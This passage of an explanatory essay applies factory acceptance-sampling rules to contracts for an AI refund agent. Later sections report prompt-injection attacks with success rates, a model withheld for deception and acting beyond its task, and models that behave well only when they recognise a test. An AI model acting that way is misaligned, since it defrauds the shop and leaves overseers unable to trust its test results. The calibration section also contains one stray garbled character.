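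The fees are modest for a shop that loses $40 on every mistake. The test of 1,900 decisions costs about two-thirds of the $8,800 that the shop might pay for a month's use of the model, and less than the shop would lose on 143 wrong refund decisions. For a shop with 1,000 requests a month, the same test would cost more than the agent could save. Small shops could pay into a common pool, like the one the researchers in Gujarat set up to pay the auditors, and use it to fund one large test with results broken down by kind of request.

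### What public measurements can tell a deployer

Some independent firms already test AI models without waiting for a buyer to ask. One of them, Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), it reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

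These figures are valuable because the developers did not pick the questions. A shop that wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person could use them to decide which models to try first. It could not put them in a contract as failure rates, because they cover general facts rather than refunds and leave out the questions that the model got right. For example, a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 24 percent of all questions. A model with the same guessing rate that answers 90 percent correctly gives a wrong answer to about 6 percent.

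### Fitting the agent to an error limit

A shop that can't change the agent's failure rate can still send the most doubtful decisions to a person. If the agent can't reliably estimate its chance of error, the shop can use a rougher uncertainty score, but it has to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted decisions within a limit, such as 2.5 percent.

The obvious method is to choose the loosest threshold that meets the limit on a set of labelled past decisions, but a threshold chosen this way can还 break the limit on new ones. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show this for an earlier rule of this kind. With a limit of 2.5 percent, it takes 39 correct decisions to offset one accepted mistake. As the threshold loosens, the error rate among accepted cases rises or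 falls with each new case, so the loosest threshold that appears to meet the limit tends to be one where the labelled cases happened to be favourable.

The paper's method begins with a cautious threshold, checks on separate data that its error rate is safely inside the limit, and then loosens the threshold by a restricted number of cases. Suppose the cautious threshold accepts 60 percent of requests with a 1 percent error rate, and the shop has 5,000 labelled decisions for the final step. By one of the paper's formulas, the threshold can move past only 46 more of those decisions, or about 1 percent of them, so the guarantee requires many labelled decisions for little loosening. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of labelled decisions, so the error rate at any one shop's threshold could exceed the limit.

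An overall limit can hide a high rate of disagreement in one kind of decision. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, studied when a compressed medical model can replace the full version. They used 2,500 decisions to accept or reject a finding, drawn from the records of 2,484 patients. When they limited overall disagreement between the two versions to 5 percent, one compressed model still disagreed with the full one on 17.4 percent of the rejections it was allowed to make. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of decision fixed this, in some cases by sending every rejection to the full model.

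The refund shop has the same reason to set separate limits for grants and refusals, because a low overall rate could hide many customers who were wrongly refused. But Lazem and Teahan controlled agreement with the full model, and agreeing with that model when it is wrong repeats its mistake. The shop would therefore have to calibrate against decisions its reviewers had checked.

The contract also has to say what the failure rate is a percentage of. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts ten of 100 requests and gets two of those wrong. Its error rate is 20 percent of the requests it accepted but 2 percent of all requests. A developer could therefore meet a 2.5 percent limit measured across all requests with a model that gets a fifth of its accepted requests wrong.

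Sun and colleagues send each request through a chain of models until one is confident enough to answer, and divide a total error limit among the models. That limit was 45 percent of all requests in their main comparison, so the results do not show that the method works at 2.5 percent.

All of these guarantees assume that the labelled decisions and the future ones come from the same source, in the sense that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. If the shop calibrates in June, the guarantee doesn't cover the gift returns in January. If the developer supplies the labelled decisions, the guarantee applies to the developer's mix of requests, which may differ from the shop's. The methods are most useful to a shop that already samples its own requests at random. Such a shop can enforce a limit without the developer's help if it can get the uncertainty scores.

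### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside checks of AI companies are about to become more common in the US. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies made the underlying commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary (*What's In A Name?*, 2026).

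Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors will start before the standards they are supposed to check against have been set. The announced terms also leave open whether an auditor will measure failure rates at all, how it would choose test cases, how much access it would have to the models, and whether deployers would see the results.

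The companies hire the auditors, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The study of factory audits suggests that large audit firms may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, but the government could find out by having a second team repeat a random share of the tests. Even a good audit of a company's safety controls would not measure how often the model decides a shop's refunds wrongly. It could confirm how many versions and test runs lay behind the developer's published figure, which the shop can't easily check for itself.

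## What follows a pass, a failure or a change of model

An importer usually has another order of kettles on the way after accepting or refusing one. Under the switching rules, the results so far determine how strict the next inspection will be. A deployer that samples an AI model's decisions every week could apply similar rules, but only if the next week's decisions come from the same model.

### The rules step by step

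Inspection starts at the normal level. The Department of Defense's 1989 standard then changes it under these conditions:

| Change | Condition | Effect on the kettle order |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two refusals within five or fewer consecutive lots | 200 tested, 8 defectives allowed instead of 10 |
| Tightened to normal | Five acceptances in a row | 10 allowed again |
| Tightened to a stop | Five refusals in total under tightened inspection | No more acceptances until the factory fixes the cause |
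| Normal to reduced | Ten acceptances in a row, few defectives in those samples and steady production | 80 tested |
| Reduced to normal | One refusal, or irregular production | 200 tested |

SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart of the international version, has the same numbers for tightening, relaxing and stopping. Under the 1989 text, the rules apply to each class of defect separately, so a run of scratched kettles doesn't tighten inspection for dead heating elements. Only a lot's first inspection counts, so a factory can't improve its record by repairing a refused lot and passing reinspection. After a stop, inspection resumes at the tightened level.

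In 1963 the Department of Defense stopped inspection once ten consecutive lots had remained under tightened rules. A factory with refusals at the fifth and tenth of those lots would have been stopped after only two refusals, because it never had the five acceptances in a row needed to leave tightened inspection. The 1989 rule stops inspection after five refusals, so it would let that factory continue. It would stop a very bad factory sooner than the 1963 rule, after five or six lots.

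A factory with a good record can move to reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample. Under the 1989 tables, the kettle order passes if no more than seven of the 80 kettles tested are defective, but six or seven defectives return the next order to normal inspection. The smaller sample gives the buyer less protection. If the factory's defect rate rose to 5 percent, its orders would pass 95 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent under normal inspection, and about five orders would go through reduced inspection before normal inspection returned.

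ISO later replaced the count of defectives with a switching score, which has to reach 30. For the kettle plan, an order adds three points if it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL, with no more than seven defectives in 200. Otherwise, the score returns to zero. A factory exactly at its AQL has about a one in four chance of producing ten such orders in a row. An amendment, ISO (2011), lets the responsible authority accept ten passed lots instead of the score.

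### Accepting some lots without inspection

The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which a buyer accepts some randomly chosen lots without inspecting them. According to ISO's final draft, a product can qualify once its last ten lots have met the criteria, and the inspector then checks two lots in five on average. The choice has to be random so that the factory can't prepare for the lots that will be inspected.

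Skip-lot inspection used to have its own ISO standard, whose 2005 edition lists strict conditions. The supplier must inspect every lot itself, keep records, and have had no change that might harm quality. The product must have a stable design and, unless the parties agree otherwise, six months of production at the AQL or better. Skip-lot inspection is never allowed for isolated lots or for products with a class of critical defects. The kettles wouldn't qualify, because a live metal body is a critical defect that could kill someone.

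A lunch box might qualify to have only two orders in five inspected. Suppose its inspector uses the same plan as for the kettles, and the factory's defect rate rises to 5 percent. The uninspected orders all pass and the inspected ones pass 58 percent of the time, so the buyer accepts about 83 percent of all orders. The 2005 standard therefore also requires a reason to believe that the uninspected lots are as good as the inspected ones.

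### How the rules put pressure on the factory

The switching rules give the AQL its force by making a poor factory's orders fail more often. With the earlier figure of $5,000 to sort and repair a refused order, the average cost of refusals per order is:

| True share defective | Normal inspection | Tightened inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $65 | $330 |
| 5% | $2,100 | $3,400 |
| 7.6% | $4,500 | $4,900 |

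If the factory stays at 5 percent, inspection stops about seven orders after it is tightened, and the factory then loses the sales as well. Losing the sales is a much larger threat than the repair bills, but an importer that orders twice a year would take about six years to reach that point and would probably have changed factories by then. The rules work best for a buyer that receives a batch every week or month.

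### A refused order of kettles

Suppose the inspector finds 12 dead kettles in the sample of 200, two more than the contract allows. The best estimate is that 300 of the 5,000 in the order are dead, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 150 to 500. The factory can sort the dead kettles from the good ones, offer a discount or lose the sale.

Sorting the refused lot is usually the first choice. Under the 1963 standard, the supplier can resubmit a refused lot only after rechecking every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones. The responsible authority then decides whether to use normal or tightened inspection, and whether to check for all kinds of defect or only the kind that caused the refusal. *MIL-DTL-642E*, an American military specification, is stricter. It requires tightened inspection for all reworked lots, and the supplier must disclose the earlier refusal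 and keep those lots separate from new ones.

These rules matter if the factory only pretends to sort. If 5 percent of the kettles are defective and the factory resubmits the order unchanged, the order has a 58 percent chance of passing a second normal inspection and a 33 percent chance of passing a tightened one. If the factory tests every kettle and removes nine in ten of the defective ones, about 0.5 percent remain defective and the order is almost certain to pass either inspection.

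Honest sorting also limits what the importer receives over the long run. The average outgoing quality is the average defect rate after the factory has sorted every refused order and replaced the bad units. It is roughly:

average outgoing quality = p × P(p)

Here p is the incoming defect rate and P(p) is the chance that an order passes without sorting. For the kettles, the average defect rate the importer receives peaks at about 3.3 percent, when 4 percent of the factory's output is defective. Above 4 percent, more orders fail and are sorted, so the importer receives fewer defective kettles.

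Whether a discount makes more sense than sorting depends on the cost of sorting. At $1 to test each kettle and $3 to repair each dead one, sorting this order would cost about $5,900. The importer would lose about $9,000 by taking 300 dead kettles at $30 each, so it would want a discount larger than the cost of sorting. A discount suits both sides only when fewer than about 185 kettles are dead or the importer can't wait. Cancellation costs the factory the most, and whether the importer may cancel depends on the contract and the law.

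### What a buyer can still claim after a pass

A passed inspection doesn't normally end the buyer's rights, but it can start deadlines. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods applies by default to sales between businesses in its member countries, including China and the United States. Under Article 38, the buyer must examine the goods as soon as practicable, but may wait until they arrive if the contract involves shipping them. The importer should therefore check some kettles in its own warehouse even if the order passed at the factory.

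Under Article 39, a buyer loses the right to rely on a defect unless it tells the seller what is wrong within a reasonable time after it discovered the problem or should have. The buyer must give this notice within two years of the handover, unless a contractual guarantee runs for a different period. A heating element that burns out after three months can therefore still support a claim. Under Article 40, a seller who knew about a defect and hid it can't use late notice as a defence.

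Most US states apply Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code to domestic sales of goods. A buyer can generally inspect goods before accepting them and can refuse a single delivery that departs from the contract in any way. After accepting the goods, it can revoke acceptance only if the defect substantially reduces their value and, for example, was hard to find before acceptance. It can still claim damages if it notifies the seller within a reasonable time.

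Under both laws, the inspection report is important evidence. If ten of the 200 sampled kettles are dead, the order passes, but the importer knows about those ten and has reason to expect more. If it says nothing, it may lose its claim for the dead kettles. The parties can avoid a dispute over this by stating in the contract whether a pass is final, and for which defects. The American code also lets them make an outside inspector's finding binding.

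The shop with the refund agent can't count on either law, because both cover goods and access to an AI model on the developer's servers looks more like a service. Some American courts have, however, applied the code to software. The shop's contract would need its own rules on how soon the shop must report a fault and what it can claim after the agent has passed a test.

### Whether new versions form a continuing series

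Because ISO's scheme covers one production process at a time, a new version of the refund agent would normally start a new series, even if it keeps the old name.

The developer's way of building and testing models could be treated as the process, and each release as a lot. A developer whose last five releases all passed probably deserves more trust than one whose releases all failed. But a rule that waits for two refusals in five releases would take more than a year if the developer released a version every three months. A new model can also be much better than the last one at most requests but worse at one kind of request. A developer's good record is therefore a reason to try a new version, but it doesn't justify a smaller test.

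| Change | What happens to the record | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model | It starts again | Full test |
| The developer adjusts the same model or its instructions | It starts again | Both versions on the same requests |
| The shop changes its policy, prompt or tools | It starts again, on the shop's responsibility | Both set-ups on the same requests |
| The developer changes servers or supporting software | It continues, if the model behaves as before | Weekly sample |

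The contract needs a rule for changes the shop makes, because otherwise either side could blame the other for a bad result. If the shop adds a discount lookup tool and the failure rate doubles, rerunning the same requests without the tool will show whether the tool caused the increase. This works only if the shop makes one change at a time and keeps the earlier set-up.

### How updates have changed error rates

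Updates can greatly change an AI model's error rate. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

Their first draft had reported a far larger drop, from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, on a test of only primes. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried composite numbers and found that the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly "composite", whatever the number. The update had changed the model's behaviour, but testing only primes made the change look like a collapse. A shop that tested only refunds the agent ought to grant could make the same mistake.

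An update can also pass the developer's tests and still go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model had done well in standard tests and a small trial with users, although some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off. Three days later, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which it could do quickly because it still had that version ready to run.

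Keeping the model version fixed does not fully protect a deployer either. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers and software made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic said its own evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting. The shop's sampling might have missed the early stage too. Even if every affected decision had been wrong, the refund agent's failure rate would have risen only from 2.5 to about 3.3 percent. At that rate, it would still pass a test of 500 decisions, with 18 failures allowed, about seven times in ten.

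### Version pinning and notice

Version pinning means requesting one dated version of a model from the developer, instead of using a general name that may later point to a newer version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered this in 2025, and OpenAI advised customers to pin the versions they used in production. Google promised two weeks' notice by email before it changed the model behind a name ending in "latest", so a shop using such a name would have had that long to test the replacement.

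Providers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave three months' notice before withdrawing its GPT-4.5 preview from its service for developers in July 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its released models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for as long as the company exists, but this gives customers no right to use a retired model.

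Serving old versions ties up computing hardware, so developers have a reason to limit how many they offer. But the notice periods are short compared with the time ISO's rules take. Sixty days' notice leaves room for at most nine weekly tests of a new version, and ISO's rules call for ten passes before lighter inspection. The shop should start testing a new version when it comes out rather than wait for the old one's retirement notice.

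### A switching scheme for the refund agent

The refund agent makes about 23,000 decisions a week, so each week can be a lot. The shop and the developer could keep 2.5 percent as the good level and 5 percent as the bad one, and agree on these stages:

| Stage | Sample | Failures allowed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 1,240 recent requests, before release | 44 | A pass leads to normal checks, and after a failure the old version stays |
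| Normal | 500 decisions a week | 18 | Two failed weeks in five lead to tightened checks, ten passes in a row to lighter ones |
| Tightened | 500 decisions a week | 16 | Five passes in a row lead back to normal checks, two failures to the old version |
| Lighter | 200 decisions a week | 8 | One failure leads back to normal checks |

An agent that gets 2.5 percent of decisions wrong would enter tightened checks by chance about once every two and a half years, while one that deteriorated to 5 percent would enter them after about two weeks. Those two weeks would cost the shop about $46,000 more than usual in wrong decisions, so a faster rule is worth adding. After any failed week under normal checks, the shop draws another 500 decisions from the same week for $1,500. If that sample also fails, the shop returns to the old version at once. Under this rule, an agent at 5 percent has an 83 percent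 chance of removal after its first full week, while one at 2.5 percent would be removed about once in eight years.

The shop has to set the rule beforehand and keep both results. Otherwise, it could use the second sample to retest the agent until it passes.

Lighter checks, which use a small sample every week, cost $600 a week instead of $1,500. Skip-lot inspection would cost the same on average if the shop ran the full test in two weeks out of five, but it would detect problems more slowly. An agent whose failure rate rose to 5 percent would fail a test after about a week and a half with the small weekly sample, and after almost three weeks with skip-lot inspection. Skipping makes sense in a factory because it saves the inspector a journey, but the shop has no journey to save, and its agent can also make critical mistakes, such as paying a stranger.

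When an agent with a good record is updated, the shop can compare the old and new versions on the same requests. If the only choices are to grant or refuse a refund, exactly one version is wrong whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 2,000 requests. Reviewers check those 60 for $180 and find that the new version is wrong on 40 and the old one on 20. The new version's failure rate is about one percentage point higher, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Two separate samples would need to be about twice as large for the same precision.

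### When the shop can't go back

Returning to the old version is a better remedy than a factory can offer, because it takes minutes and needs no repair. But it doesn't undo the refunds the agent has already decided wrongly. The shop still has to find the affected customers, and it can't take back money sent to people who weren't entitled to it.

The shop also cannot go back to the old version if the developer has withdrawn it. If the new version then fails its test, the shop must either return the work to its staff, losing the $200,000 a month that the agent was saving, or use a version it has just judged unacceptable. A fault in servers that the two versions share may affect both. And the old version's record is a poor guide to how it will perform now if the refund policy or the mix of customers has changed since the shop last used it.

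A contract could require the developer to keep the old version available until a successor passes the shop's test, for perhaps a year at most so that the shop can't block retirement indefinitely. A large customer might get such a clause. A small customer could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own or rented servers, so the developer couldn't retire it, but the customer would have to maintain the system.

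Even if the shop successfully returns to the old version, the developer is under little pressure, because it may earn the same $8,800 a month from either version. If the shop wants the scheme to push the developer towards better models as well as protect the shop, it needs a lower price after a version fails or a realistic option to move to a competitor.

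## Failures that the two parties cannot settle between themselves

An importer and a factory can bargain over scratches and dead heating elements because they bear most of the cost, but they don't bargain over how many kettles may electrocute someone. Huang (2018) writes in *When to adjust AQL to better reflect quality expectations* that almost all importers, whatever they sell, want the AQL for critical defects at or near zero. A developer and a deployer also face failures that they can't reasonably settle between themselves, and physical danger is only one of the reasons.

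### What a limit of zero means

According to ISO's *Sampling procedures* (1995), which ISO still recommends reading with the 2026 edition, nobody can name a tolerable percentage of critical defects. If the test doesn't damage the goods, the inspector should check every item, and a single critical defect is enough to refuse the lot. This is stricter than sorting, in which the inspector removes the defective item and continues. Where possible, the factory should also stop production until it finds the cause. Even the best inspectors miss some defects, so customers are safe only if the factory doesn't make dangerous goods. A factory that expects the inspector to remove them has less reason to prevent them.

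The critical row in the kettle contract is much weaker than this. Sampling 200 kettles and allowing no live ones is the table's ordinary plan for an AQL of 0.065 percent, or about three live kettles in 5,000. An order of 5,000 with 72 live kettles would still pass about one time in 20. So "zero" in the contract means only that the inspector found no live kettles in the sample.

When a test destroys the item, the inspector can't check everything, and ISO gives a formula for the sample size:

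n = (N − d/2) × (1 − β^(1/(d + 1)))

N is the lot size, d is the largest number of critical items the buyer would tolerate in the lot, and β is the chance of finding none of them if the lot contains d + 1. In ISO's example, N is 3,454, d is 6 and β is 0.001, so the inspector has to destroy 2,165 items and find no critical defect. An importer that wants a 99.9 percent chance of catching a single live kettle in a lot of 5,000 has to set d to 0, which gives a sample of 4,995.

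ISO also suggests a way to avoid such samples. If a component must never break under a load of 2,000 kg, the parties can require it to hold 2,500 kg and treat a break below that as a major defect. They can then use an ordinary sample to measure how often components come close to the dangerous limit. The refund shop could similarly count the payments blocked by the program that compares the payee's account with the order. Each blocked payment is a near miss, and a rise in near misses is a warning even if no money has gone to a stranger.

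The shop could also copy the rule that one critical defect stops production. If the agent pays a stranger about once in a million decisions, it would stop about once every ten months, which the shop could probably tolerate. If it does so once in 10,000 decisions, it would stop ten times a month. When a defect doesn't seem to justify stopping, ISO suggests reclassifying it as major. By doing so, the parties admit that they are willing to accept some of these failures.

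The law applies to kettles whatever the contract says. EU rules let companies sell only safe consumer products. In the US, an importer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, even if the order passed inspection. Public limits can also differ between markets. Huang notes that the EU expects patient examination gloves to meet an AQL of 1.5, stricter than the FDA's 2.5.

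### Customers who had no say in the rate

When a customer returns a dead kettle, the importer loses $30, so it has a reason to care about the customer's loss when it negotiates the AQL. The refund agent decides whether customers get their money back, so when it wrongly refuses them, the shop doesn't bear much of their loss.

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a customer $80, and the shop keeps that money but loses $50 in future business, for a net gain of $30. If half of the agent's 2,500 monthly mistakes are wrong refusals, 1,250 customers lose a total of $100,000 a month. A developer could make the agent more attractive to the shop by turning wrong grants into wrong refusals, without changing the 2.5 percent failure rate.

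An average failure rate can also hide much worse results for one group of customers. If the agent fails on 1 percent of requests from nine-tenths of customers and on 16 percent from the other tenth, perhaps because they write in a second language, its overall failure rate is 2.5 percent. The agent can then meet the contract without either party noticing the difference between the groups.

Customers can sue, and some have won. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But few people will go to a tribunal over $80. If one in 50 of the refused customers does and is awarded $80, the shop pays $2,000 a month for $100,000 of harm.

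### One flaw in every shop

A bad update from an AI developer can harm every deployer on the same day, whereas a bad lot from a factory harms the importer who bought it.

Suppose 1,000 shops use refund agents, and each shop has a 1 percent chance in any month of a fault that costs it $100,000. If the faults are independent, about ten shops, and almost never more than 20, have one each month. The total monthly loss stays close to $1 million, and an insurer could cover it for a little over $1,000 per shop per month. If all the shops use the same model and the fault is in the model, the average loss is the same, but it comes as a single $100 million loss in one month out of 100. The insurer then needs $100 million in reserve, and a developer that could easily compensate one shop may be unable to compensate all of them.

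Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability to Delta at less than $10 million. Each customer had its own contract, and none dealt with the combined loss.

Kettles can share a flaw too, such as a badly designed thermostat. If every kettle has it and the test looks for it, the inspector will find it in the first one. A flaw in an AI model may appear only with a rare kind of request. If 1,000 shops each test 500 decisions, a flaw that affects one decision in 50,000 would turn up about ten times in the 500,000 combined results. Most shops would not see it at all, and a shop that saw it once would probably dismiss it as a chance mistake. Shops would therefore gain from reporting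 failures to a common register, but few will set one up on their own.

### Attackers who look for failures

The failure rate discussed so far applies when customers simply ask for refunds. Some people will try to make the agent fail, for example by sending a message or attached document with a hidden instruction to approve the payment. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document it published with that model in November 2025, reported how often such attacks worked in a test built by the security company Gray Swan from strong attacks. The last column shows what the rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success:

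| Attempts | At least one success, as reported | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The figures are a year old, and newer models may resist attacks better. The reported success rates rise more slowly than they would if each attempt were independent, probably because some of the test situations were hard to attack however often the attacker tried. Even so, the attack success rate against the same model is 5 percent or 63 percent depending on how many attempts the attacker makes, so a contract that gives only one rate has to specify the number of attempts.

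The rate can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose hardly anyone attacks the refund agent in May, so a random sample of 500 decisions contains no attacks and the agent passes at 2.5 percent. In June, somebody posts a message online that reliably gets a refund, and 2,000 people who aren't entitled to one use it. The failure rate rises to about 4.4 percent. At $80 a refund, the shop loses $160,000. Nobody could have used May's sample to predict how many people would attack the agent in June, even though the sample was random and the reviewers graded it correctly.

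The parties could still agree to hire testers to make 100 attempts on each of 50 tasks, and set a limit on how many tasks can be successfully attacked. They could also give the developer a deadline for blocking an attack once the shop reports it, and require a person to approve any payment above $100. These terms limit the damage without anyone having to forecast how many attackers there will be.

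### A developer that held back its own model

Developers set some limits themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that in tests the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without checking back for directions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

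This is like a factory rejecting its own goods before the importer's inspector arrives. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is some evidence that it takes its standard seriously. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and it could lower the standard next time. Jain's explanation describes kinds of behaviour but gives no failure rate, so a deployer can't tell how far the model was from passing.

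Persistence and restraint can conflict, so a contract that measures only wrong refunds could miss other failures. A more persistent refund agent might look up more orders and make fewer wrong decisions, but it might also open records it has no permission to see. A shop with such a contract would prefer the model that OpenAI held back.

OpenAI also limits what a model may be capable of, even if it works perfectly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses that threshold by being good at hacking, and a failure rate would not measure the danger because the model would be doing what its user asked.

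### Proposed powers to block a model

The US government already influences AI releases informally. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Bills before Congress would turn such requests into legal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December.

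| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | A licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models | Government safety standards, and liability to third parties |

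Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Developers may release several generations of models in that time.

A regulator that can block models has its own producer's and consumer's risks, since it may block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. When the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A licensing system such as MONITOR's holds a model back until the developer gets approval. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress puts more of that burden on the regulator. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill's threshold for blocking a model is more than $1 billion in damage, or more than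 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. A damage threshold is incomplete without a probability. Almost any powerful model might cause $1 billion in damage, so officials would have to decide whether a chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000 counts as a threat.

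Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers models already in use. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models. If the government shut down the model behind the refund agent, all 1,000 shops would lose their agents at once, so each shop needs staff who can take over.

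### Liability or public minimums

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful: holding them liable for harm afterwards and regulating them beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks and the cost of reducing them. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when somebody has been harmed, while a regulator checks everyone. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

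The argument for contract and liability is strong for most of the refund agent's mistakes. The shop knows what a wrongly granted refund costs it, and the developer knows what preventing one would cost. A regulator that set a single maximum failure rate for all AI agents would know neither. The rates with the lowest total cost for the two kettle factories were 1.2 and 4.9 percent, so a single legal limit would have been wrong for at least one of them. A law can also make harm more expensive without setting a failure rate. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, although it's unclear whether a wrongly refused refund would count.

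Shavell's two arguments for regulation apply to other failures. Few customers who are refused a refund sue, so a court would have to award each successful one about 50 times the loss to make the shop bear the full cost. Now suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so it expects to pay only $1 million a year and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The largest AI companies could pay more, but no payment would bring back people who died. A new EU directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable without proof of fault for injury and damage to property, but it excludes purely financial losses such as a missing refund.

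Campaigners add that companies can't be trusted to set the standard. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents that companies had not fully disclosed. They also want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The original FRONTIER Act of July aimed instead for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three bills in the table would override stronger state laws.

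The campaigners' letter makes a good case that somebody other than the developer should set the minimum, but it doesn't help a regulator choose one, and neither does the EU AI Act set one. For refunds, a law could set a public minimum without using percentages, by giving every refused customer the right to have a person review the decision within a week. That would protect customers whatever rate the shop had negotiated, and shift much of the cost of wrong refusals back to the shop.

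### Sorting the refund agent's failures

| Failure | Who loses most | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grants a refund against the policy | The shop | A negotiated rate |
| Decides correctly but gives the wrong reason | The shop, through complaints | A negotiated rate |
| Refuses a customer who is entitled to a refund | The customer | A negotiated rate, with a legal right to review by a person |
| Fails far more often for one group of customers | That group | A legal limit on the difference |
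| Reveals a customer's address | The customer | Privacy law, with automatic checks on every message |
| Obeys an attacker's hidden instruction | The shop | A test with a fixed number of attempts, and a cap on payments |
| Deceives its testers or acts without permission | Possibly people with no link to the shop | A release decision by someone other than the seller, and a way to shut the model down |

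The first two rows suit an ordinary contract because the shop bears the loss and can count the failures. In the next three, the law has to protect customers who weren't part of the negotiation, though the shop may still demand a stricter rate than the law requires. The last two need something other than a rate. An attacker can change how often the agent fails, and a model that deceives its testers makes the count unreliable because it might behave well only when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

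The shop can move a failure from one group to another by changing what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can't pay more than $100 without a person's approval, 300 successful attacks in a month cost the shop at most $30,000, and the shop can bargain with the developer over who pays. The shop can also reduce the harm from unauthorised actions by giving the agent access only to the orders it has to decide on.
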